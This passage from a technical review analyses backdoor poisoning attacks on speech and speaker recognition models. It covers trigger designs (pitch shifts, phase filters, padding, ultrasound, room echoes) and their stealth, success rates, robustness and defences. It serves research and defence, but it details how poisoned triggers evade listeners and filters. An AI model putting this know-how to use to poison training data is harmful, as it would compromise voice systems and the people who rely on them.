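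10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 4) ≈ −6 dB

By this measure, the upside-down recording is far worse than speech with optimised noise at 20 dB, which most volunteers in an earlier test found suspicious.

More generally, if a filter shifts a steady tone by a phase φ without changing its strength, the ratio is

−20 × log₁₀(2 × |sin(φ ÷ 2)|)

The all-pass filter that Xiong and colleagues use as a trigger shows how misleading waveform error can be. At its default setting, the filter shifts a 1 kHz tone by about 50 degrees, which gives a signal-to-error ratio of only 1.5 dB. Yet it delays sound at that frequency by just 0.15 milliseconds, about a quarter of the smallest delay that listeners noticed in the tests with clicks. At 4 kHz, a steady tone comes out unchanged, so the formula gives a perfect score, although the delay is longest there and listeners are most likely to hear it.

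The ratio is no more useful for changes of pitch or pace, because the peaks of the altered recording no longer line up with those of the original. If the two recordings have equal power and are uncorrelated, their difference has twice the power of either, so the ratio is about −3 dB, the same as if the speech had been replaced with a song at the same volume.

### Clear words in a strange voice

Word recognition tests have the opposite weakness, because people can understand speech that sounds very odd. Koffas and colleagues ran such a test on their guitar effects, in which 30 participants heard 250 clips and three people judged each clip. Random guessing among the 30 possible words would be correct about 3% of the time.

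The scores given earlier were 95% for untouched clips, 89% for the chorus and 45% for the combination of pitch shift, distortion and chorus (style 3). The pitch shift alone scored 71%, distortion scored 80%, and styles 4 and 5 both scored 86%.

If the clips were spread evenly over the untouched speech and the six styles, each score comes from about 107 answers and could be off by up to ten percentage points. The difference between 86% and 89% could therefore easily be chance, but the low score for style 3 is well outside the likely error.

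Koffas and colleagues ran this test to check that the effects preserve the original audio, and concluded that the effects degrade it slightly. But a participant who heard "stop" in a heavily distorted voice and answered "stop" would be correct, and the question gave participants no way to report the distortion.

Cai and colleagues later asked ten people whether clips with the guitar effects sounded natural, and every answer was no. They used what they call the "third style" of the earlier attack, which could mean style 3 or, because the numbering starts at 0, style 2, the chorus alone. They say they picked it for its attack performance and that other styles might be stealthier. Koffas and colleagues name styles 2 and 5 as their most effective, which suggests that Cai and colleagues used the chorus. But the chorus had the best word recognition of all six styles, so the remark about stealthier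 alternatives fits style 3 better.

If the naturalness test used style 3, its score of 0% is easy to explain, because the pitch, the roughness or the doubling would each make a clip sound unnatural, even to listeners who understood the word. Nearly half the answers in the word test were still correct, because people can often recognise a short command from its vowel and a consonant or two. If the naturalness test used the chorus, the gap between the two tests is even wider, with listeners understanding 89% of the words but judging none of the clips natural.

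Programs that check only the words in a recording can miss a change of voice. Yao and colleagues also applied their transcription and speaker checks to earlier attacks. After voice conversion, the transcription program got only 1.24% of the words wrong, but the speaker verification system almost never matched the new voice to the original speaker.

Xiong and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 1,000 recordings with and without their filter. The word error rate rose from 6.48% to 6.73%, and the character error rate fell from 2.74% to 2.69%. The short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) score was 0.9933 out of 1. STOI compares how the energy in 15 frequency bands rises and falls in the original and filtered recordings, over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. A delay of 12 milliseconds in one narrow band hardly affects that comparison. The high score is therefore good evidence that people can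 understand the filtered speech, but weak evidence that they can't hear the filter.

### What ten listeners can establish

The test by Cai and colleagues is the main evidence that pitch and voice triggers sound natural. Ten participants heard five clips for each attack and judged whether each one sounded natural. They judged none of the clips natural for three of the earlier attacks, which used guitar effects, short sounds such as birdsong (Shi and colleagues) and background sounds (Liu and colleagues). They judged 98% of PBSM clips natural, and 100% of the clips with untouched speech, converted voices or an ultrasonic pulse.

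Cai and colleagues don't say how they divided the clips among the participants. If everyone judged every clip, each attack received 50 judgements, and 98% would be 49 out of 50. Even a perfect score from 50 judgements leaves room for some detection. If each judgement has a probability p of being "unnatural", the chance of getting none in 50 is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), so a score of 100% is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 5.8%. With one "unnatural" verdict, as for PBSM, the limit is about 9%. The test can't show whether converted voices sound more natural than PBSM, but it clearly separates both from the three attacks that scored zero.

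A detection rate of 6% could matter to the attacker, because a reviewer who played 200 poisoned samples would hear about 12 that sounded odd. The reviewer's response would depend on how many untouched clips also sounded odd.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 judgements are independent, which overstates the evidence when ten people hear the same five clips. If a pitch shift sounds worse on some voices than on others, as it probably does with children's and men's voices, the number of clips matters more than the number of judgements. Five good clips out of five are compatible with up to 45% of all clips sounding wrong. Similarly, if some people are much better than others at hearing the trigger, a panel of ten who all miss it is compatible with up to 26% of the population hearing it.

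The perfect score for ultrasound is evidence about hearing only if the equipment reproduced the tone. Speech Commands clips can't hold an ultrasonic signal unless they are converted to a higher sampling rate, and Cai and colleagues don't describe how they converted or played them. If the files or headphones did not reproduce the pulse, the participants heard clean speech. They would probably have given the same verdict with the pulse present, given what is known about hearing, but the test adds little to that knowledge.

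### Telling people what to listen for

In the earlier test of whistles and optimised noise, the 20 volunteers received a short introduction to backdoor attacks before listening. Each task had 100 clips, of which 70 were untouched and 30 contained a trigger, with ten clips for each of three kinds. This mix imitates a poisoned dataset, in which most recordings are clean.

The warning seems to have made listeners much more critical. They called only 78.4% of the untouched clips clean, while participants in the test by Cai and colleagues called every untouched clip natural. The two tests used different clips and wording, so the warning may not explain the whole gap. Still, an attack that scores 98% with unsuspecting listeners could score much lower with listeners who have been warned.

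The test designers chose not to ask listeners whether triggered clips matched the originals. They argued that a clip with an added whistle differs from the original but need not seem suspicious. This is reasonable for studying people who check datasets, since they don't have the originals.

Even so, the results show more detection than "imperceptible" suggests. At 30 dB, volunteers called the clips clean in 68% of 200 judgements, while the figure for untouched speech comes from 1,400 judgements. If the judgements were independent, a gap of more than ten percentage points between the two figures would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The volunteers therefore probably noticed something in a minority of the clips, unless the ten clips chosen for the trigger already sounded worse before it was added.

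Cai and colleagues tested modulation triggers on a larger panel of 30 volunteers, with five clips for each attack. The shares of clips judged natural given earlier, 96.6% for the loudness trigger and 90.6% for the wavering one, fit 145 and 136 out of 150 judgements. With 150 judgements, the true share of loudness-trigger clips that sound unnatural is unlikely to exceed 7%. However, the judgements still cover only five clips per attack, and listeners were still asked whether each clip sounded natural.

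### Software in place of listeners

Yao and colleagues used PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) as a measure of human perception. Telephone engineers developed this program to compare a transmitted recording with the original, and it gives scores from −0.5 to 4.5. The next table compares the PESQ results with the share of clips that listeners called natural in the 2023 test by Cai and colleagues.

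| Recording | Listeners: natural | PESQ | Words the program got wrong | Speaker still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 100% | 2.43 | 0% | 99.2% |
| Short sounds such as birdsong | 0% | 1.23 | 19.5% | 78.7% |
| Background sounds | 0% | 1.04 | 23.1% | 56.7% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 100% | 1.54 | 10.5% | 86.7% |
| PBSM | 98% | 1.96 | 2.67% | 93.6% |
| Voice conversion | 100% | 2.15 | 1.24% | 0.9% |

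The software and the listeners rank the triggers in mostly the same order. Added sounds score worst on both measures, while PBSM and voice conversion score closer to clean speech.

Ultrasound is the exception, because listeners found every clip natural while PESQ scored it well below PBSM and the transcription program got a tenth of the words wrong. A tone above the range of hearing should not cause errors in a program that works with ordinary speech frequencies. The most likely explanation is that Yao and colleagues created the tone in clips with a 16 kHz sampling rate, which would turn a 21 kHz tone into an audible one at 5 kHz. They also describe ultrasonic triggers as being as sharp as noise, which suggests they could hear something. If this is right, the low PESQ score is accurate, but the tone they tested wasn't ultrasonic.

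Yao and colleagues' rhythm trigger scored 2.37 on PESQ for words stretched to twice their length and 2.25 for words squeezed to half. They give 2.43 for clean speech but don't explain what they compared it with, and a clean recording compared with itself should score close to the maximum. PESQ also aligns the two recordings by shifting parts of them in time, but it can't undo a stretch, so a word at half speed should match its original badly and score low. The stretched words scored almost as high as clean speech, which suggests that they weren't compared with the same words at normal speed. The scores therefore aren't evidence that the change of pace is hard to hear.

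Ye and colleagues also relied on software to assess their speed trigger: UTMOS and NISQA, two neural networks trained on human ratings to predict a mean opinion score without the original recording for comparison. UTMOS scored 974 of 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings above 3, the middle of the scale. The count fell to 913 in tempo mode, which keeps the pitch constant, and to 751 in speed mode, which lowers it. The corresponding NISQA counts were 925, 886 and 845.

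Ye and colleagues conclude that the quality remains acceptable, and point out that an attacker can choose which recordings to use. This helps the attacker, who could run the same software and discard the clips with low scores. But a score above 3 means only that raters would probably call the sound at least fair. It doesn't measure whether they would notice that the speaker is talking unusually slowly, since a slow, clear voice can get an excellent rating.

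### The conflict over PBSM

Xiong and colleagues used UTMOS, NISQA and a third predictor, SSL-MOS, to compare seven attacks. They made their own versions of the earlier attacks. Each cell of the table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of recordings that scored above 3.

| Recording | UTMOS | NISQA | SSL-MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 4.08 (99.4%) | 4.07 (94.7%) | 4.31 (99.5%) |
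| Padding | 3.99 (99.2%) | 4.04 (93.9%) | 4.31 (99.4%) |
| PBSM | 1.29 (0%) | 1.85 (1.1%) | 3.14 (44.9%) |
| Speed change | 3.53 (86.3%) | 3.73 (90.5%) | 4.13 (95.0%) |
| Loudness change | 3.64 (94.7%) | 3.97 (92.7%) | 4.29 (98.5%) |
| Fixed phase (PhaseBack) | 3.92 (97.8%) | 3.78 (87.4%) | 4.28 (97.4%) |
| Borrowed phase (StealthPhase) | 3.98 (98.4%) | 4.06 (94.4%) | 4.29 (99.7%) |
| Phase filter (GDBACK) | 4.03 (99.0%) | 4.08 (94.6%) | 4.28 (99.6%) |

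For most attacks, the quality scores agree with listeners' reports. On UTMOS, 94.7% of recordings with the loudness trigger scored above 3, and volunteers found 96.6% of its clips natural. Filtered speech scored almost the same as clean speech on all three predictors, but Xiong and colleagues report no listening test to compare with those scores.

PBSM is the clear outlier. Its UTMOS scores averaged 1.29 and no recording scored above 3, although Cai and colleagues' participants had accepted 98% of its clips. Xiong and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

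The panel's small size doesn't explain this on its own. If half of all PBSM clips sounded unnatural, the chance of getting at least 49 "natural" verdicts in 50 independent judgements would be less than one in a trillion. The choice of clips could matter much more. Cai and colleagues don't say how they picked the five they played, and ten people's verdicts on five unusually good examples would be weak evidence about the rest.

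The two tests also measured different things, naturalness and quality. A crackling phone message sounds natural but has poor quality, so a clip could pass one test and fail the other. This difference might explain a moderately low score, but the average was 1.29, close to the worst rating on the scale. Listeners who would rate a clip as bad would probably find something unnatural about it.

The predicted scores may be wrong. UTMOS and SSL-MOS were both trained on ratings of synthetic and converted speech, and they may be unreliable for kinds of speech that were rare in their training data, such as an adult voice with a child's resonances. Their disagreement over PBSM, which SSL-MOS gave a tolerable 3.14, supports this. Since their training was similar, there is no obvious reason to trust one score over the other.

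But the speed trigger is evidence against a simple bias towards normal pitch. At the rate Xiong and colleagues used, it lowers the voice by nearly four semitones, close to the five by which PBSM raises it, and the average UTMOS score was still 3.53. UTMOS may penalise raised pitch more than lowered pitch, but it evidently doesn't give a low score to every voice shifted this far. The flaws left by pitch-shifting software and the added high-pitched signal are more plausible causes of PBSM's low score.

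The clips also differed in length and source. Cai and colleagues played one-second clips from Speech Commands, which volunteers had recorded on their own devices. Xiong and colleagues used three-second segments of longer recordings. A longer clip gives listeners more time to notice strange resonances, and a cleaner recording makes small flaws more obvious. But a 100-millisecond signal takes up a tenth of a one-second clip and only a thirtieth of a three-second one, so the extra length should make that part of the trigger less prominent.

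The most likely explanation is that the two versions of PBSM sounded different. The published formulas for the attack don't match its description in words, so a team that followed the formulas would get a different result from one that followed the description. Cai and colleagues list the size of the pitch shift and the length of the loudest segment, but not the loudness of the short signal, and a louder signal would do more damage. Xiong and colleagues list a shift of five semitones, a segment of 100 milliseconds and an unexplained "extension parameter" of 150.

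Yao and colleagues made a third version, using the same dataset as Cai and colleagues. Its PESQ score was 1.96, compared with 2.43 for clean speech, and a transcription program got only 2.67% of the words wrong. This is weak evidence because there are doubts about how they calculated PESQ, but it is closer to the listeners' judgments than to the UTMOS score.

Results for the speed trigger suggest how much scores vary when one team repeats another's attack. In speed mode, 75.1% of Ye and colleagues' recordings scored above 3 on UTMOS. Xiong and colleagues got 86.3% at the same rate, though their clean recordings also scored slightly higher. On NISQA, the share was 84.5% for Ye and colleagues and 90.5% for Xiong and colleagues. Differences in recordings and software alone may therefore shift results by about ten percentage points, which is far too little to explain the gap for PBSM.

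Two inexpensive tests could settle the matter. One team could run the three predictors on the clips that Cai and colleagues played to their participants, and another could play Xiong and colleagues' versions to a new panel. If the predictors scored Cai's clips well and the listeners rejected Xiong's, the difference would lie in how each team made the trigger. If people rated the same clips highly and UTMOS scored them low, the predictor would be wrong about this kind of speech. Until then, the 98% figure describes five clips from one version of PBSM, and researchers can't assume it applies to every implementation.

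### A test that could show a trigger is inaudible

To show that listeners can't tell a triggered clip from clean speech, researchers need pairs of clips that are identical apart from the trigger. In an ABX test, each trial would use a triggered recording and its own original at the same sampling rate. The two should also be equally loud, unless the trigger is a change of volume. Researchers should check that the headphones reproduce the trigger. For attacks that use a voice converter or pitch shifter, they could run another set of clips through the same software without the trigger. This would show whether people hear the trigger or flaws the software leaves in everything it processes.

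Unlike a question about naturalness, an ABX test has a known chance level of 50%. The rarer the detections researchers want to find, the more trials they need. If listeners hear the trigger in 20% of trials and guess in the rest, they will be right 60% of the time, and about 150 trials give an 80% chance of showing that they do better than guessing. If they hear it in only 6% of trials, they will be right 53% of the time, and the test needs about 1,700 trials for the same chance. Thirty people could do that with just under 60 trials each, using many different voices and words.

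The researchers should also report each person's score, because an average can hide one or two listeners who hear the trigger reliably. About one in 26 people would get at least 12 of 16 trials right by guessing, so in a panel of 30 we should expect about one such score even if nobody hears the trigger. Testing that person again would show whether the score was luck.

Finally, the participants need to know that some clips have been altered, and they should hear a few examples before they start. Blauert and Laws found that listeners could detect considerably shorter delays after training, so an untrained panel may miss a trigger that an experienced checker would hear. An investigator replaying a suspicious recording also already knows to look for tampering. A separate panel that knows nothing about the attack could still judge whether the clips sound natural, as a bystander would.

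## What does an attack lose when its trigger is harder to hear?

There is good evidence that weakening a given trigger lowers its success rate. Smaller pitch shifts, gentler swings in loudness, shorter phase delays and fainter tones all succeeded less often in the studies that varied them.

It is less clear whether types of trigger that people barely notice succeed less often than those they notice easily. Tests within a single attack can't settle this, because changing one setting alters both what people hear and what the model receives. Across different attacks, a trigger that is easier to hear doesn't always have a stronger effect on the model. People can't hear a 21 kHz tone, but a model that receives those frequencies can easily detect it. A change of volume can be easy to hear, yet it rarely worked as a trigger for audio language models.

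### Seven attacks on the same models

Xiong and colleagues ran seven attacks under the same conditions. They took 251 speakers from each of the LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1 datasets and trained three speaker recognisers on three-second clips. Each attack altered 5% of the training clips and relabelled them as one target speaker. The table lists the attacks by their UTMOS quality scores; clean speech averaged 4.08.

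| Attack | Predicted quality | Average success | Lowest and highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM (raised pitch, short signal) | 1.29 | 99.9% | 99.84%, 100% |
| Speed Master (slower playback) | 3.53 | 97.9% | 92.59%, 99.93% |
| Amplitude modulation (changing loudness) | 3.64 | 83.6% | 61.27%, 97.83% |
| PhaseBack (fixed phase) | 3.92 | 90.6% | 65.34%, 99.12% |
| StealthPhase (borrowed phase) | 3.98 | 76.1% | 59.42%, 95.73% |
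| PaddingBack (silence at the end) | 3.99 | 65.3% | 25.56%, 82.97% |
| GDBACK (phase filter) | 4.03 | 97.0% | 94.66%, 99.70% |

Among the six attacks in the table other than GDBACK, the worst-sounding one succeeds most often, and success falls almost steadily as quality rises. The rank correlation between quality and average success is −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off.

GDBACK has the best predicted quality of all seven attacks and the third-highest success rate. Including it weakens the correlation between quality and success to −0.61. If the two were unrelated, seven attacks would show a trade-off at least that strong about one time in twelve. Predicted quality also can't explain much of the gap in success among the four best-sounding attacks, which differ by only 0.11 points in predicted quality but range from 65% to 97% in average success.

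Scores from another predictor, SSL-MOS, are only weak evidence of a trade-off. GDBACK has the third-lowest quality score, but five of the attacks, including GDBACK, are within 0.03 points of each other, too close for their order to mean much.

The comparison needs some caution because Xiong and colleagues designed GDBACK. They tuned its settings on LibriSpeech with ECAPA-TDNN, one of the three recognisers, but gave each of the other attacks a single fixed configuration. They also chose the 5% poisoning rate because GDBACK becomes reliable at that level. GDBACK's success ranged from 95.57% to 99.70% across five target speakers, and the main comparison uses the speaker with the highest figure. Differences of a few points between attacks may therefore reflect the choice of target, but GDBACK's average lead over StealthPhase and PaddingBack is much larger.

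The PBSM result may also exaggerate the trade-off. This version's very low score suggests that its added signal is louder than the original's, which would both lower the quality and make the trigger easier to learn.

### Comparisons with little sign of a trade-off

Cai and colleagues compared six attacks on keyword recognisers, poisoning 1% of the training data and averaging the results across four networks and two versions of the dataset. The three attacks that their listeners rejected, which used guitar effects, short environmental sounds and background sounds, succeeded 95.6% of the time. The three that listeners accepted, which used ultrasound, a converted voice and PBSM, succeeded 96.0% of the time.

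Cai and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks succeeded more often because they were less stealthy. The background sounds fit this explanation, since they succeeded more than 99% of the time on every network. But the guitar effects had the lowest average success rate of the six, 91.5%, even though no listener found them natural.

The averages suggest that a trigger can sound natural with little or no loss in attack success. They are weaker evidence about triggers that make a small audible difference, because a converted voice sounds natural but is easy to tell from the original.

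In their study of padding, Ye and colleagues compared silence at the end of a clip with two of the guitar styles. The guitar effects succeeded 94.81% to 99.99% of the time, and the silence succeeded more than 99% of the time in every test. An older method that blends a fixed pattern into the recording did worst, at 89.11% to 98.44%. However, they poisoned 10% of the training data, which was enough for nearly every attack to work. Triggers that are harder to hear may be less effective only when the model has fewer poisoned examples to learn from.

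How much of the recording a trigger changes may matter more than how loud it is. In a three-second clip, PaddingBack changes only four or five of the roughly 300 windows, while GDBACK filters the whole clip. The amount changed can't be the full explanation, because StealthPhase also alters the whole clip and did only about 11 points better than PaddingBack on average.

### Why did PaddingBack do so much worse?

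Results for the silent version of PaddingBack fell the most between the original study and the comparison by Xiong and colleagues. Both teams used 600 samples of padding and tested two of the same networks.

| Network and dataset | Original study, 10% poisoned | Later comparison, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 99.55% | 82.97% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 99.87% | 70.84% |
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 99.74% | 25.56% |
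| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 99.44% | 64.10% |

The lower poisoning rate is an obvious possible cause. If the threshold that Ye and colleagues found between 2% and 10% is above 5% for some models, halving the rate could cause a large drop. The number of poisoned recordings may have fallen by more than half. VoxCeleb1 has 1,251 speakers, and Xiong and colleagues used about a fifth of them. If the original study used them all, Xiong and colleagues had roughly a tenth as many poisoned recordings from that dataset.

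However, the same changes hurt PhaseBack, which both teams also tested, much less. It lost about eight points or fewer in three of the four combinations, while PaddingBack lost at least 16 in all four. Something specific to padding probably contributed to PaddingBack's losses.

One possible explanation is the fixed clip length, which means the silence must have replaced part of the recording. The model should still be able to detect the zeros. But if the software also padded recordings shorter than three seconds with zeros, some clean clips would have ended the same way under their correct labels. Training on those clips would weaken the link between silence and the target speaker. This could affect LibriSpeech, which has some very short recordings, but not VoxCeleb1, whose recordings all last about four seconds or more.

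Cropping could do more damage. Many LibriSpeech recordings last more than ten seconds. If the attacker adds silence to the end of one and the developer then takes a random three-second piece, that piece will almost never include the silence. The model would then train on ordinary speech with the wrong speaker's name and no trigger. This can't have happened to every clip in the comparison, because the attack would have failed almost completely, but random cropping during training could have removed or moved the silence in some of them.

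Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the test at 10% with three-second clips, then at 5% with padding that lengthens the clip. The answer matters because an attacker who can only alter the data doesn't control how the victim crops it. A developer who crops recordings could disable PaddingBack by accident, just as converting them to 16 kHz removes an ultrasonic tone.

### Other costs to the attacker

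An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model needs a trigger that works on many models. In the seven-attack comparison, PBSM's success rate varied by less than 0.2 percentage points across the three networks and two datasets. GDBACK's varied by 5 points and Speed Master's by 7, but the other four varied by 34 to 57. On RawNet3 with VoxCeleb1, PhaseBack had its lowest success rate, 65.34%, and StealthPhase had its highest, 95.73%, so an attacker without access to the model couldn't tell which of the two to choose.

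Audible triggers can be unreliable too. Amplitude modulation, which makes the voice audibly rise and fall in volume, succeeded at least 94% of the time in its original study. Xiong and colleagues measured success rates as low as 61.27% at the same poisoning rate.

Making an attack harder to hear may also mean poisoning more data. Speed Master needed to poison 0.6% of the data when the change of speed also changed the pitch, and 2% when the pitch stayed the same. But the 21 kHz tone worked with less than 1%, so an inaudible trigger can still be easy to learn.

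Poisoning more data also puts more recordings of other people in the target speaker's folder. With 251 speakers and 5% of the data relabelled, as in the seven-attack comparison, that folder would contain about twelve recordings of other people for every one of the target speaker.

Correct labels would remove this problem, but PBSM and the converted voice both did worse with them, even with nine times as much poisoned data. Xiong and colleagues leave correct-label attacks to future work, so GDBACK's high success rates apply only to attacks with false labels. The optimised noise described earlier was quiet and worked with correct labels, but the attacker had to design it on a stand-in model.

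Other attackers keep their success rate high by taking more control of the training. Shi and colleagues optimised their trigger and the model together, and report in *Audio domain position independent backdoor attack* (2022) an average success rate above 99% in both digital and physical tests. Krčo and colleagues' attack needs no audible change, because the trigger is the target's ordinary voice, but the attacker has to control the model's fine-tuning. In both cases, the attacker needs much more access than somebody who can only add recordings to a public dataset.

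### What survives a loudspeaker and a room

Xiong and colleagues played 200 triggered clips for each recogniser from a smartphone and recorded them on a computer one metre away, in an ordinary room. GDBACK's success rate went from 100% digitally to 96.5% over the air with ECAPA-TDNN, and from 98.5% to 99% with x-vector. Only RawNet3, which receives the raw waveform, had a large drop, from 96% to 78%.

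It may seem surprising that a trigger made of small delays survives in a room full of echoes. The effect of a room can be described by its impulse response, which is what a microphone would record if somebody made a single, perfectly short click. It contains the click itself followed by all its echoes. If the loudspeaker plays x and the impulse response is h, the microphone records

h ∗ x + n

where n is background noise and ∗ stands for convolution, which adds together a delayed and weakened copy of x for every echo. GDBACK's filter is also a convolution, with its own response a. The order of two convolutions doesn't matter, so

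h ∗ (a ∗ x) + n = a ∗ (h ∗ x) + n

Playing filtered speech in a room therefore gives the same result as recording ordinary speech there and filtering it afterwards, except that the noise stays unfiltered. This holds as long as the equipment doesn't distort the sound and nothing in the room moves. The delay around 4 kHz remains, but the echoes add other delays that can make it harder for a model to detect.

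Tests of ECAPA-TDNN with simulated echoes fit this explanation. The table gives the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, or to a millionth of its energy.

| Reverberation time | Accuracy on clean speech | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No reverberation | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 seconds | 83.2% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 89.6% |
| 0.8 seconds | 40.2% | 82.0% |

The backdoor still worked in conditions where the recogniser could no longer do its normal job, including background sound. With music 5 dB below the speech, the recogniser's accuracy fell to 28.7%, but the attack still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Competing speech at the same level reduced the attack's success rate to 88.2%.

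These figures don't show how the attack would perform on a system built for real rooms. A reverberation time of 0.5 seconds is common in furnished rooms, and a recogniser that misidentified almost half its users there would be unusable. A developer would train the model on speech with echoes, which could make the backdoor more or less reliable. Some of the apparent successes could also be ordinary errors, so it would help to know how often the model assigns clean speech to the target after the same playback.

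Silence at the end of a clip survives much less well, because room noise and echoes of the last word fill the gap. With a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds, those echoes fade by only 4.5 dB in 37.5 milliseconds. This is one reason PaddingBack would need the additional training that Ye and colleagues mention before it could work over the air.

In Cai and colleagues' playback test, attacks using a converted voice succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 53% for PBSM. A converted voice affects the whole word and doesn't depend on a short high-pitched signal.

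### Using the room as the trigger

If a room changes every sound in a consistent way, an attacker can use that change as the trigger. In *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a model to respond to the echoes of one particular room. The attacker then speaks normally in that room, without a loudspeaker or any other device.

The attacker first needs to estimate the room's impulse response, because measuring it with test sounds would attract attention. Chen and colleagues use the room's dimensions, the positions of the speaker and microphone, and the reverberation time, which they calculate with Eyring's formula:

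Reverberation time = 24 × ln(10) × V ÷ (−c × S × ln(1 − α))

Here V is the room's volume, S is the total area of its surfaces, c is the speed of sound (343 metres per second) and α is the average share of sound energy that the surfaces absorb. One of their test rooms measures 6.80 by 5.85 by 2.70 metres, so V is about 107 cubic metres and S about 148 square metres. If the surfaces absorbed 20% of the sound, the reverberation time would be about 0.52 seconds.

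A neural network trained on more than 58,000 impulse responses then produces several plausible ones for the room. The attacker applies these to the training recordings of one word or speaker outside the system's normal categories, and gives those recordings the target label. If the attacker poisoned every category, ordinary users would set off the backdoor too, because everybody in the room speaks through the same echoes. The clean recordings get echoes from other rooms, which developers often add to make a model more robust, so the model has to learn this room's echoes in particular.

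With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack's average success rate across five rooms ranged from 92.85% to 98.52% on keyword recognisers and from 97.41% to 100% on speaker recognisers. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by less than three percentage points. These tests used a loudspeaker in place of a human attacker. When five volunteers spoke instead, average success rates ranged from 43.39% to 95.05% on keyword recognisers and from 85.71% to 100% on speaker recognisers.

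Chen and colleagues compared this trigger, a room's echoes, with four added sounds. Thirty volunteers heard examples of clean and altered clips, then tried to identify the altered ones among 20 new clips. They detected 86.66% of the clips with background noise, 76.66% with a tone, 74.39% with an optimised sound, 49.54% with ultrasound and 21.67% with the room's echoes. Chen and colleagues don't report how often volunteers wrongly called clean clips altered, so some of the 21.67% may be guesses.

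Volunteers detected the ultrasonic trigger surprisingly often, and in about three quarters of those detections they correctly placed it at the end of the clip. They couldn't have heard the 21 kHz tone, but they may have heard a click as it began, or noticed that the clip was a quarter of a second longer. In the study by Cai and colleagues, by contrast, the panel called every ultrasonic clip natural.

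The trigger that volunteers noticed least was also among the most successful over the air. It is activated by the room's echoes, which the pure tone, the ultrasound and the optimised sound have to survive. The pure tone and the ultrasound became much less effective when played in a room. The optimised sound, which Chen and colleagues based on the attack by Shi and colleagues, succeeded between 35% and 98% of the time, below the original claim of more than 99%.

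The attacker gives up flexibility instead, because the attack works reliably only in the chosen room. It also had to poison at least 5% to 6% of the training data for a good success rate. When Chen and colleagues simulated the attack in a different room of similar size and materials, success fell to between 36.7% and 68.8% for commands, and between 41.7% and 91.7% for speaker recognition. It usually fell much further in dissimilar rooms. Even in the right room, success for commands was as low as 63.4% at one of 41 positions, and rearranging the furniture caused a large drop.

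## Can software find triggers that people miss?

Software may easily find a trigger that is well hidden from people. For example, people can't hear a 21 kHz tone, but a program can find one by measuring the energy above 20 kHz, where speech has almost none. However, a friend of the speaker would immediately notice a converted voice, while a program with no other recordings of the speaker would find only ordinary speech.

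Cai and colleagues use this argument against ultrasonic triggers. GDBACK's phase filter is hard to spot on an ordinary spectrogram, but a program that measured the delay at each frequency might detect it.

### Cleaning the recording

The simplest defence is to process every recording before it reaches the model. A low-pass filter or a lower sampling rate removes an ultrasonic tone. It can also remove PBSM's short high-pitched signal, but not the raised pitch of the voice. Without that signal, PBSM's success rate was still 65% in the ten-word test described earlier and 70.62% with 30 words. Cai and colleagues did not test a converted voice this way, because filtering can't restore the original speaker's voice.

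Xiong and colleagues tested four kinds of cleaning against GDBACK. One of them, the 3.4 kHz low-pass filter described earlier, ruined two of the three speaker recognisers without stopping the attack. The table shows results for the other three. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean recordings, then the attack success rate.

| Cleaning | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89%, 99.70% | 99.56%, 98.71% | 99.33%, 94.89% |
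| Conversion to 8 kHz | 10.32%, 91.81% | 9.98%, 78.40% | 55.60%, 96.72% |
| Phase jitter | 98.85%, 99.66% | 99.56%, 98.65% | 99.22%, 94.85% |
| Random all-pass filters | 98.92%, 99.66% | 99.56%, 98.75% | 98.31%, 93.40% |

Conversion to 8 kHz removes all sound above 4 kHz, yet the attack still succeeded 78% to 97% of the time. The drop in RawNet3's accuracy is puzzling, because the low-pass filter removes more treble yet left the network's accuracy at 94.13%. The conversion may have changed something else. For example, the software may not have returned the clips to the 16 kHz sampling rate that the network expects.

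The three networks had learned from speech with its treble intact, which probably explains why two of them failed without it. If a developer filtered the training recordings as well, the network would learn to work without treble, and the poisoned samples would lose most of their trigger before training. Below 3.4 kHz, GDBACK's default filter delays sound by at most about 2 milliseconds, and attacks trained with such short delays had little success. Xiong and colleagues did not test filtering the training recordings, and an attacker who expected it could move the delay to a lower frequency.

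Phase jitter, which changes phases at random, and random all-pass filters had almost no effect on the attack. A random disturbance is unlikely to cancel a delay of several milliseconds at one particular frequency. Reversing GDBACK's filter stops the attack, but the defender would need to know the filter's settings. Xiong and colleagues don't report how strong their random disturbances were, so stronger ones might work better.

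### Removing everything that isn't speech

A voice activity detector cuts a recording into short frames, estimates which ones contain speech, and discards the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sound* used a detector called Silero to protect Whisper from environmental sounds used as triggers, with results that varied by sound and test conditions. The trigger in that attack comes before or after the spoken phrase, so it is relatively easy to separate. A detector that discards whole frames can't remove a sound that overlaps with a word, and it would normally keep speech with a changed pitch, voice or emotion because it is still speech.

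Ye and colleagues report that Silero and a second detector failed to find the silence that PaddingBack adds, and show results for two recordings. *Hidden in Plain Sound* objects that Ye and colleagues don't report the detectors' settings and seem to have used the defaults, even though the settings can make a large difference. Detectors often ignore very short pauses to avoid splitting words, which could explain why these two missed 37.5 milliseconds of silence.

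Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, remove added sounds even when they overlap with speech. Their software first decides whether a recording is suspicious, using an adapted version of STRIP, a defence from image recognition. It mixes the recording with 100 others, one at a time, each with a tenth of the recording's power. For each mixture, it calculates the entropy of the model's answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

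Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to word i. With ten words, H is 0 if the model gives one word a probability of 1, and about 3.32 if it gives all ten the same probability. Mixing a clean clip of "stop" with other words should spread the probability across more words, which raises the entropy. If the clip contains a strong trigger for "left", the model should still give "left" a high probability, so a low average entropy is suspicious.

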